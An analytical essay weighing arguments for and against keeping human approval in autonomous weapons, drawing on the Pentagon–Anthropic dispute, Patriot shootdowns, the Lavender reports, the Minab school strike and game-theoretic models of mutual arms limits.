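Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a much narrower example in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes it as a case in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound. On the podcast where he gave the example, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), Michael said the 90 seconds run from launch until the missile separates and releases decoys, after which the defender no longer knows which object carries the warhead. He wanted to hit the missile before then with weapons in orbit, as part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield.

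The whole kill chain has to fit into ninety seconds. Sensors must spot the launch, computers must work out the missile's course, a person must approve the shot, and an interceptor must get there. An interceptor flying at six kilometres a second needs 50 seconds to cover 300 kilometres. If detection and tracking took another 25, only 15 seconds would be left for the decision and everything else. These figures are only an illustration, and Michael did not give his own. The time left for a person would also depend on money, since more interceptors in orbit would put one closer to the launch.

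Michael also gave a reason that did not depend on speed. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, in which case a person approving the shot would mostly be confirming the computer's judgement.

He called the missile case low risk because the interception takes place in space against something "that's trying to hit you". He ranked other cases by how much harm a mistake would do. If a laser misses a drone, not much happens, so the military can tolerate errors, but it would accept less risk in a densely populated area. He told Pirate Wires (2026) about hundreds of drones descending at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked on the podcast who could oppose a laser that shot them down by itself. When asked about letting a machine decide to kill, he said the Pentagon was "not even close" to that and would not consider a system ready if it posed a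 real risk to civilians.

This is a sensible way to sort missions, but his estimate for the missile doesn't account for the missile's location. In its first 90 seconds, a missile is still over or near the country that launched it, so a mistaken shot at a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, for example, might be an American attack on China even if it hurt nobody.

Michael then used these examples to seek a much broader permission from Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. By his account, which Anthropic disputes, the company offered exceptions for the missile and the drone swarm. He replied that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use for the next 20 years, and he asked to use the models for anything lawful. The missile case shows that a rule needs at least one exception. The argument for a general permission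 depends on a different premise, that nobody can list in advance the fights in which speed will matter. That premise is plausible, but it gives no reason for removing the human from any particular fight.

### When the person cannot keep up

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think that giving human operators better software instead of removing them will fail in a large, fast war (Hill and Gerras 2024). They reject the argument that people and machines, being good at different things, must do better together than either would alone. Even if people have some advantage, they argue, the combination does not win, because the person becomes a bottleneck. In a network of many sensors and weapons, one late decision makes the next one out of date, and the delays add up.

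They compare the officer in the loop to Lucille Ball in *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt and stuffs them into her hat and blouse to hide that she has fallen behind. They predict that officers under similar pressure will approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the system's settings without permission. The force will believe that a human is in control when the machine is deciding in practice. The machine will also be less reliable, because people will be using it in ways its designers did not intend.

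Hill and Gerras argue that keeping an overloaded human involved loses speed without gaining judgement, which is a stronger claim than that people are slow. They support it mostly with psychology and analogy, and it applies only where decisions arrive faster than people can handle them. In the comedy, the supervisor sets the pace by having the belt sped up. In missile defence the enemy sets the pace, but in a bombing campaign a commander can often slow it by approving fewer strikes a day. Hill and Gerras do not weigh the military disadvantages of slowing down against the benefit of a real human decision.

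### The arguments against waiting

Conditional restraint assumes that a state can keep humans making the decision now and catch up later if it has to. In their 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande disagree, writing that Russia is learning from every engagement of the autonomous systems it fields in Ukraine, and that the United States cannot match that rate "by deliberating". Combat shows a weapon's owners how it fails, including which decoys fool it and how jamming affects it. A state that waits for proof that its rival has gained an advantage would start without that knowledge.

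The paper's own account of the war makes the point less clear-cut. It calls some Russian systems fully autonomous, but it also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can manage a whole attack by itself. In a typical mission on either side, a commander still decides whether to strike. The paper's best example of learning in war is Delta, which Ukrainian volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map and which grew, one application at a time, into a system for coordinating drones. Ukraine learned all this while people were still making the decisions. In the paper, the pressure for more autonomy also comes largely from jamming and staffing, since a single small attack drone can take three to six people to operate.

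Bondar and Mande propose that the United States start experimenting with autonomous weapons at once, on its own training ranges rather than in battle. The plan is reasonable but fits poorly with their premise. If a country can learn what it needs on training ranges, it can do so while keeping the human decision in war, but if only combat can supply that knowledge, the ranges will not be enough. As a middle course, a country could run targeting software alongside human operators in real operations and record what it would have attacked, without letting it fire.

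Hill and Gerras (2024) give a different reason not to wait. In the closing essay of their series, they write that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping people from developing horrible weapons. They think governments do better at controlling a weapon after it has spread, especially when both sides have it. They expect Russia and China to press ahead because their working-age populations are shrinking, because their rulers fear coups, which machines do not stage, and because they fear falling behind the United States. Work had also predicted that authoritarian governments would automate, but he thought it would make them weaker.

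This may well be right as a forecast, although Hill and Gerras assert the record more than they demonstrate it. But they also conclude that moral concerns *should* not limit the development of such weapons. They rightly warn that "we should not do it" does not mean "we cannot do it", then make a similar mistake by inferring what the United States ought to do from what states will probably do. If adversaries will ignore an objection, that is a reason to prepare for their weapons, but it does not show that the objection is wrong or that building the same weapons is the best preparation. Their point about fear also applies to Russia and China, which would have more to be afraid of if the United States developed these weapons. Hill and Gerras see this danger and want arms control alongside development, but they argue that a country without the weapons would have no place in the negotiations.

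### Missile defence and strikes on people

These arguments are often taken to support two claims. The modest claim is that a state should remove human approval in missile defence, where an attack can arrive too fast for people to handle. The strong claim is that it should also remove human approval in offensive strikes on people. American policy has accepted the modest claim in some form since at least 2012. T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, goes much further in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, calling it "morally imperative" for democracies to develop and field autonomous weapons and to use them if necessary.

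The evidence for the modest claim does not support the strong one. A defender cannot control when a missile arrives, but an attacker can usually choose when to strike and can often take another minute to look. A missile can be identified by its speed and course. A person's intentions have to be inferred from behaviour, and Ramos's platoon inferred them wrongly even with three sources of information. A warship that waits too long may sink, whereas an attacker who waits is more likely to lose an opportunity.

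Some offensive fights, such as dogfights, leave as little time as missile defence, and Kendall's flight is relevant evidence for dogfights. Shooting down a crewed aircraft kills people, but the target is a recognisable military machine and there are usually few bystanders at that height. A state could therefore let software fire in air combat without accepting that software should choose which people to shoot on the ground.

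Kendall rejects any line between good defensive weapons and bad offensive ones, because most weapons can both attack and defend, and an autonomous air defence system can shoot down an airliner. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because the only sharp boundary is between preparing to fire and firing, and a country could cross it secretly by changing the weapon's electronics. He is right that calling a weapon defensive does not guarantee it is safe. But his objection is mainly to treaties, which have to define weapons in a way other countries can check. A country making rules for its own forces can limit where a weapon fires by itself, at what targets and for how long. Michael's sorting of missions by risk is a rule of that kind.

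Officials sometimes answer questions about the strong claim with examples that fit the modest one. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst described how the Pentagon was linking AI targeting to autonomous munitions, then asked Michael whether the rules were keeping pace with its autonomous warfare group, whose budget was due to rise from $225 million to about $55 billion. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael agreed the rules needed updating. His examples were machines to hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and the interceptor in orbit. Both are good cases for autonomy, but they don't address whether a munition should pick out people to attack. He did add that the policy would have to allow for different levels of risk.

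Kendall's Israeli tank is harder to classify than any of these. Its crew, like a warship's, has little time, but the shot may have come from enemy soldiers, from a house with a family in it, or from a friendly patrol firing by mistake. Settling whether to automate the trigger would require comparing how often the software and human gunners, under the same fire, hit the people who shot at them and how often they hit someone else, not just measuring how fast the tank fires back.

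## The case for keeping a human decision, and whether hurried approval counts

Most people who want a person to approve each attack accept that machines react faster. Their military argument is that speed also multiplies mistakes, and that a person who notices one can stop it before it spreads. Suppose a faulty update makes a targeting program mistake buses for troop carriers. A commander who has to approve each strike may stop to question the first target that looks odd. Without that approval, thirty drones running the program may all hit buses in the same minute. Thirty human gunners would also make mistakes, but probably not the same one at the same moment.

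Ramos builds his case on his own mistake, so he can hardly be arguing that people are reliable. He argues that soldiers infer what someone intends from context and behaviour, while software only matches "pixel arrays" to patterns it has learned. He attributes to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others the view that more data and computing power will close this gap, and he rejects it. This argument is the weakest part of his article, because how a system works inside doesn't settle how often it is wrong, and AI already does many things that people once thought needed human understanding.

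His firefight does support a more modest point. He learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call, and a person who gets such a call starts to doubt everything else he has heard. A weapon that has lost its radio link would not receive the call.

In published comparisons, people have been more accurate than software. According to Air Force Times, Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and image recognition has improved since then. The drop in bad conditions is more relevant here than the averages, because an enemy will try to create bad conditions. Ukrainian drone makers told the newspaper that they leave the final strike to an operator, partly because camouflage defeats automatic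 targeting and bystanders are at risk.

### Fooling the machine

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, sets out the military case most fully in *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report. The report starts with the distinction that worried Selva, between a weapon that follows rules an engineer wrote and one that learned its own. A learned system does well on inputs that resemble its training data but can fail without warning on others. Maven's image software was trained largely on data from American operations in Afghanistan. It was little help to analysts trying to follow refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

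An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. He can poison the training data, for instance by adding pictures with false labels, so that the system mistakes a common civilian lorry for a military one. He can also alter objects on the battlefield. Researchers have stuck strips of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition program classify it as a speed limit sign. A human driver would still see a stop sign. ARI concludes that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that algorithms miss.

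That holds for a person who looks at the sign, but not for one who sees only the words "speed limit" on a screen, and ARI itself writes that an operator has no way to notice poisoned data in real time. The person protects against deception only if he has evidence of his own. Suppose a decoy fools the software one time in five and a human observer one time in five, and the two fail independently. The decoy then fools both one time in twenty-five. If the observer simply accepts what the software reports, the figure goes back to one in five. But a force that waits for the software and the observer to agree will also pass up more real targets.

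### Weapons that commanders trust

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that there would "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence". White and Schogol (2026), in *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*, report that he compared the problem to the first stone thrown from the first sling. The thrower had to be confident that the stone would hit his intended target. A commander who lacks that confidence will not use a weapon, however fast it is.

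Bradley's comparison does not fully support his promise. A slinger cannot call a stone back, so his confidence comes from knowing how stones fly. People could have the same confidence in an autonomous weapon that behaved as predictably, and Bradley seems to allow for this. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), he said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, as long as people are confident that it will strike only where they intend. This reasoning supports keeping a person in the decision only until tests are convincing.

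Distrust has changed how the US Army uses an automatic weapon at least once. In 2003, after a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British aircraft, the Army put its Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. The Army valued the Patriot's speed less once soldiers had reason to fear that it would kill allied pilots.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. A commander may therefore trust a weapon too little when it is new and too much after a year of good results. Neither level of trust is evidence of how the weapon will behave against an enemy who has studied it.

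### The law and the person who answers for it

The law of war adds reasons for keeping a human decision that do not depend on who wins. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage they expect. Precaution requires them to do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare civilians. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, notes that American, British and NATO policies on military AI differ in wording but share these rules, and that lawyers still ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

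Recognising a person correctly is only part of applying the rules. White and Schogol recount a *Los Angeles Times* report that Israeli AI targeting tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon who had once fought for Hezbollah but by then had an administrative job rebuilding a village. A drone killed him outside his family home, with human operators overseeing the strike. The system apparently found the man it was following, but whether he was still a lawful target depended on what his job involved, which a camera cannot show. The operators had the chance to ask, so the case also counts against assuming that a person in the loop will ask the right question.

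None of the three rules requires a person to approve each shot. As General Perkins pointed out, a commander who orders an artillery barrage makes his legal judgement before the guns fire. The legal case for a human decision after launch is strongest for weapons that search for a long time before they strike, because proportionality depends on who is near the target at that moment. A commander who launched such a weapon at a radar an hour ago cannot know that a family has since stopped its car beside it. Supporters of autonomy can answer that the weapon might count the people nearby, perhaps better than a tired operator would. But somebody still has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying the radar would justify, and if they decide in advance, their decision has to cover situations nobody foresaw.

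The other half of the argument is about responsibility. As soon as Ramos heard that his men had hit the wrong place, he told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Annett and Giordano write that a highly autonomous weapon spreads authority across designers, commanders and operators, and makes it harder to say who caused the outcome. Kendall's solution was to give all of them legal duties. This could work for punishing people afterwards, but it might do less to restrain them beforehand, because an engineer who signed a certificate three years ago is in a different position from an officer who knows, as he gives the order, that he will have to answer for it. Some opponents go further and argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute that view, but it can show how many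 lives would be lost by following it.

All of this assumes the person had a real choice. In an imagined scenario in The Cove, an ally's AI system recommends a target to an Australian officer at 2.47 am, with a confidence of 0.94. Analysts he has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal adviser has thirty seconds to advise him. The strike goes well, and he thinks about it for six months. Had it killed the wrong people, Australian law would have held him responsible for a recommendation he could not audit or properly question.

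### Approving what the machine proposes

Hill and Gerras wanted to remove the person from the decision because overloaded officers would only approve whatever the machine proposed. Critics of military AI also think hurried approval is a weak check, but they would allow more time for it rather than remove it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

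Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations or to miss dangers the machine did not warn them about. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which ARI cites, covered 74 studies with a focus on medicine. When decision software gave wrong advice, its users were about 26 per cent more likely to decide wrongly than people who worked without it. That is a serious effect, but it also means that many users resisted the bad advice. The review linked lower bias to training, making users accountable, and software that gives information instead of a recommendation.

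Doctors in such studies usually have more time than a Patriot crew. ARI also cites a 2004 paper in which Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, advised against high levels of automation for risky, time-critical decisions because the software will never be perfectly reliable. A supporter of autonomy could reply that people are not perfectly reliable either.

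Bias can also enter earlier in the kill chain. An officer may carefully examine each item on the screen and never learn what the software left out when it ranked and filtered the intelligence. Annett and Giordano describe a person gradually moving from making decisions to supervising them while keeping the same formal authority. This can happen without any change to the rules.

### The Patriot shootdowns

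Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March one of them destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. In April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

ARI, drawing on a study by the Army researcher John Hawley, says that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. It concludes that the difference between automatic and manual modes hardly mattered, because nobody could have assessed and overruled the system in that time. The British inquiry into the loss found instead that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought that the Patriot would probably have stopped classing the Tornado as a missile if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's course was changing. If the inquiry is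 right, the crew could have prevented the deaths by holding fire a little longer, and automation bias helps to explain why they did not.

The second shootdown happened after the Army had put its launchers on standby. A tactical director, the officer running the engagement, ordered the launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them. The system had a target in its queue and fired automatically. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure. ARI presents the case as a human ratifying a machine's decision, but the director had not accepted any recommendation. He gave an order without realizing it would make the system fire. A longer look at the radar screen would not have prevented that, but better training might have, as might a design that kept "get ready" and "fire" as separate commands.

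### Lavender and the reported twenty seconds

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he wrote that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. He reported that officers spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

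The army rejected this. It acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said such systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". According to The Cove's summary of the exchange, the army also called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". The officers remain anonymous, and no independent review has established who is right. The reported twenty seconds is therefore an allegation by insiders and does not show how long Israeli officers typically spent.

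The Cove argues that the main lesson holds despite the dispute, because an army that receives large numbers of targets from software needs a written procedure for the human decision, whether that decision takes 20 seconds or 200. The need for a procedure is clear, but the length of the decision matters more than the article allows. An officer with 200 seconds could open a recent photograph or ring a colleague, while one with 20 can do little more than read the entry.

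If the report is accurate, the enemy's speed did not make the twenty-second checks necessary. If the disputed figures are right, fifty officers working eight hours a day could have spent twenty minutes on each of 37,000 names in about a month. Most people on such a list posed no immediate threat to the officer checking it. An army may have other reasons to hurry, such as the chance that a target will disappear, but those reasons support adding staff as much as shortening the check.

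### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, though other death tolls are higher. President Trump blamed Iran in the first days (The Intercept, 2026), and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

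The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite pictures showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign. American analysts had noticed the change in 2019, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American reports, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

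At first, reporting blamed people rather than AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials who said the compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the last day or two before the attack. He argued that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have revealed the school.

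In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" before the Minab school strike, as reported by KEYT and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on AI as one cause, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

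According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said in October that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and NPR (2026) had reported earlier that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection office by about 90 per cent. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment.

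AI's share of the blame is still unclear. The false label came from people, and people had to approve the strike. Maven reportedly carried the label into a recommendation. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether a slower process would have caught the error, since the same label would have been in the file. It is also unclear whether anyone looked at a recent picture. According to The Decoder, American procedure makes checking the intelligence behind a target optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command did the check. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

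The reported failures also differ. Staff who assumed that Maven would flag stale data made the second kind of automation error, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current. Commanders who bypassed warnings made the opposite mistake. Both could have happened, with different people and different software, and a remedy for one would not fix the other.

Enemy reaction time explains neither Minab nor Lavender. The building at Minab was not moving, and planners had prepared for such a campaign long before it started. Their hurry came from the size of the target list. The Washington Post (2026) reported that American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, more than 450 a day. Commanders can argue that hitting missile launchers quickly saves lives on their own side, but that argument does not cover every fixed building on the list. A force that can propose targets in minutes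 can still take hours to check those that will not move.

### Would five seconds be enough?

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before any "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems for which any delay is too long. ARI presents five seconds as a minimum and does not claim that it guarantees good judgement, which also requires training, clear displays and superiors who want their officers to question the machine.

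ARI defends the figure with research on how quickly people grasp a situation. It says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, that they keep gaining up to about seven, and that extra time then helps less. Its main source is a 2017 laboratory study of car drivers by Lu, Coster and de Winter. The researchers showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between one and twenty seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge the cars' speeds. Participants stopped getting better at placing the cars somewhere between seven and twelve seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at twenty.

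The study therefore gives little support to the idea that five seconds is enough time to detect an error. The volunteers needed longer than that to grasp even the layout, and longer still to judge how things were moving. They also didn't have to disagree with a machine. An operator who suspects a wrong target has to understand the scene, notice that the recommendation does not fit it, and be sure enough to overrule software that is usually right, with lives at stake and a target that may be trying to mislead him. His training and a display built for the task should help. ARI's direct evidence on weapon operators comes mostly from the Patriot cases, where it says that ten seconds or less left no meaningful control. Unless those ten seconds include much more than the decision, ARI's own evidence supports a minimum above five seconds.

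The proposal would also have missed all three cases. The Patriot crews were defending troops against what looked like incoming missiles, so the exemption for time-critical defence would probably have covered them. The twenty seconds reportedly spent on each Lavender target is four times the minimum. At Minab, people had at least hours to decide, and no autonomous weapon chose the target.

The rule would constrain weapons such as attack drones that find their own targets, but it doesn't settle whether they could fire without an operator's approval. ARI describes an operator who intervenes if the machine is wrong, and also writes of making semi-autonomous operation the normal case. In the first arrangement, the weapon fires after five seconds unless someone objects, and in the second it waits until someone agrees. A distracted operator would allow the attack in the first and prevent it in the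 second. If thirty drones each start a five-second countdown at once, even an attentive operator has only a sixth of a second for each. A useful rule would have to limit how many decisions one person faces at a time, though any such limit would be a disadvantage against a faster enemy.

The strongest argument for the legal minimum is that a branch of the military that wanted a weapon to fire without approval would have to request a waiver or exemption and give its reasons. That requirement would be useful even if five seconds caught few mistakes. But the minimum might also encourage officials to treat a five-second pause as proof of human control. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, raised a similar worry about a Senate proposal on human responsibility, telling Small Wars Journal that oversight should be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

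Other proposals focus on what the person checks. The Cove suggests a script in which legal advisers first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". They also ask what the commander would want to know if he had ten more seconds. The article also proposes requiring a second person's approval for strikes with a high risk to civilians. ARI's second recommendation, less prominent than the five seconds, would require manufacturers to document where their training data came from and in which conditions a system should not operate. A crew that had read such a document might have known, before it had any target to approve, that software with little experience of Ukraine would struggle there.

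A question about independent evidence would have directly addressed the Minab error, since a recent photograph showed a playground. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old and new images is well suited to finding a school on a list of military targets, and it can run before the war begins, when a delay does almost no harm. But if CNN's sources are right, some warnings already existed in February, and the people who could act on them chose to go ahead.

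## The case for mutual limits

Advocates of mutual limits want both sides to keep the human decision, so that neither loses by the delay. Most other arguments, whether for removing the human or for keeping one, take the enemy's behaviour as given. If both tank crews in the earlier example had to wait for a gunner, neither would gain an advantage from the delay. Countries could seek such limits through a treaty open to everyone, or through a narrower understanding between two rivals about one kind of weapon.

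### Keep or remove

Whether such an agreement can last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. In a simple model, two rival countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the human decision or remove it. Each country faces four possible outcomes: both keep it, only that country removes it, both remove it, or only that country keeps it. Each country scores these outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), counting everything it cares about, including victory, its soldiers' lives, civilian deaths and the danger of an accidental war. Three rankings of the outcomes matter here, and game theorists have a name for each.

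| Game | Both keep | Remove alone | Both remove | Keep alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Remove, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Keep, whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival keeps human control of its weapons gets a payoff of 4 by removing human control from its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival removes human control, the country gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by keeping it. Removing it is better in both cases, so both countries remove it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. Promises don't help, because a country that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

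The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Here both countries do best if both keep human control, but neither wants to be the only one that does. If the rival keeps human control with probability *p*, a country that keeps it scores an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and a country that removes it scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Keeping human control is therefore at least as good when *p* is one half or more. A country that puts the chance at 70 per cent expects 3.1 from keeping it and 2.7 from removing it. At 30 per cent it expects 1.9 from keeping it and 2.3 from removing it, so it should remove it.

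The threshold of one half depends on the scores chosen. If keeping human control when the rival does not would mean a crushing defeat, scored −1 instead of 1, the threshold rises to three quarters. The more a country has to lose by being slower, the more confident it must be that its rival will also keep human control.

In the harmony game, the worst outcome is for both countries to automate their forces. A country does better by keeping human decisions even if its rival has dropped them, so neither country needs a treaty to keep humans in control.

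Keeping human control only as long as rivals do makes sense only in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gives up an advantage by waiting for its rival to remove human control first. In a harmony game, a country has no reason to remove human control even if its rival does. An official who says "we will keep the human unless others stop" is therefore implicitly claiming that the payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

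Countries make this choice again every year, which complicates it. Suppose both have the scores of a prisoner's dilemma, each values next year's score nine tenths as much as this year's, and each will permanently remove human control if it catches the other doing so. A country that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a weighted average of 2.2, compared with 3 if it had kept human control. The threat of retaliation turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if the other country notices the cheating in time. If the cheating stays hidden for seven years, the average rises to slightly more than 3, and cheating becomes the better choice.

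### Which game is real

Much of the dispute about the Terminator conundrum is about these scores. Kendall's warning that a force with a human in the loop will lose implies the lowest score for "keep alone", which rules out the harmony game. That outcome is the worst in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so his warning doesn't show which of the two games countries are in. The games differ on whether a country would rather be the only one with the faster weapons or have neither side possess them, and reaction times don't determine that preference. A government that expects its lead to last a few months, and then to face the same weapons itself, has reason to prefer that neither side have them.

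Critics who say that speed multiplies mistakes and that decoys fool software are, in effect, arguing that each side would do better to keep human control whatever the other does. Evidence could change the debate, especially evidence on how much human approval slows forces in combat and whether automated forces would accidentally start wars that neither government wanted.

The case for mutual limits is probably stronger for some missions than for others. Two navies that both let their guns shoot down incoming missiles have not harmed each other, so neither has much reason to want a limit. Both sides have more reason to limit weapons that hunt for people or for the other side's missile launchers. This favors several narrow limits over a single rule for every autonomous weapon.

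The two countries may not share the same scores either. If Washington has the scores of a stag hunt but Moscow has those of a prisoner's dilemma, Moscow will remove human control and Washington's best reply is to do the same. Work's hypothesis that authoritarian governments "naturally gravitate" towards automation was a guess about a rival's scores. Rivals also guess about American scores. A Chinese planner who reads that American officials expect the slower side to lose may conclude that the United States will remove human control, and decide that China should do so first, even if both governments would have preferred that neither did.

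### What inspectors could check

Treaties can raise each side's confidence in the other if each can verify the other's compliance. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines. Satellites cannot show whether a human approves each attack. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, and the only difference may be a software setting. A technician could also change the software after an inspection. Governments would hesitate to let inspectors see the software, since it would reveal how to fool the weapon.

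A country could also comply for years and then cheat overnight by switching on an attack mode it had built but never used. Kendall thought a ban would be unenforceable for reasons like this.

That conclusion holds for a ban on the setting, but less so for limits on things outsiders can observe. Investigators can examine wreckage and victims after an attack, and may be able to detect a weapon that seeks out people. They can also see how long a weapon circled and how far from the front it struck. Governments could keep a sealed record of every approval, publish a digital fingerprint of each one at the time, and open a single record if accused of an unapproved strike. The record would prove that someone approved the strike before the weapon fired, but not that that person had looked at the target.

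Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the stag hunt, each side needs only enough evidence to put the probability of the other's compliance above the threshold, which is a much lower standard than proof that nobody is cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that the rival is complying is not enough without some way to punish a breach.

### Violators, and the quarrel over a ban

Selva said in 2016 that any rules would have violators, but he still thought they were worth having. His critics can reply that a rule that only scrupulous countries obey leaves those countries worse off. How much worse off depends on how much a violator gains. In 2017, four years after joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons, Syria attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin. The United States responded with cruise missiles and did not consider reviving its own nerve gas, which it did not need. A country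 can punish a violation without copying it when the forbidden weapon does not decide wars. If weapons that fire without approval prove decisive, the comparison with gas fails and the critics have the stronger argument.

Work made a different argument against a ban. In August 2019, according to Breaking Defense, he accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 113 organisations in 57 countries, of being willing to sacrifice American soldiers and accept more civilian deaths "on the off chance" that a fully autonomous weapon would one day exist. He called this immoral. He thought the proposed ban was worded so broadly that it would also prohibit software that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find the right target. Without such software, he said, more civilians and friendly troops would die.

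Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, answered that the campaign wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control over the use of force". The treaty would ban weapons that did not yet exist. Requiring human control meets part of Work's charge, because software that only advises a person leaves that person in control. But "meaningful" has to exclude something. If it excludes an officer who spends a few seconds on each name in a computer's list, the treaty would restrict some uses of the targeting software Work was defending, and he was right to ask how far it reached. His claim that such software saves lives also needs evidence, and the reports about Lavender and Minab suggest that whether it does depends on how armies use it.

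Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban but does not belong to the campaign, agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighters were not the main danger. He feared swarms of cheap drones, which terrorists or brutal governments could use for mass killing once military versions had spread. He said this objection did not apply to undersea weapons or to fighters built for air combat, and he thought it unreasonable to call people immoral for estimating a risk differently. Russell suggested that Work propose treaty language that would protect the useful applications and prevent the weapons of mass destruction. He doubted that a simple cap on numbers would work, because he could not see major powers accepting low limits on small autonomous weapons that remained legal.

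Even two rivals who trusted each other completely would have a reason to keep such drones from spreading to a third party, so his argument does not depend on the two-player game.

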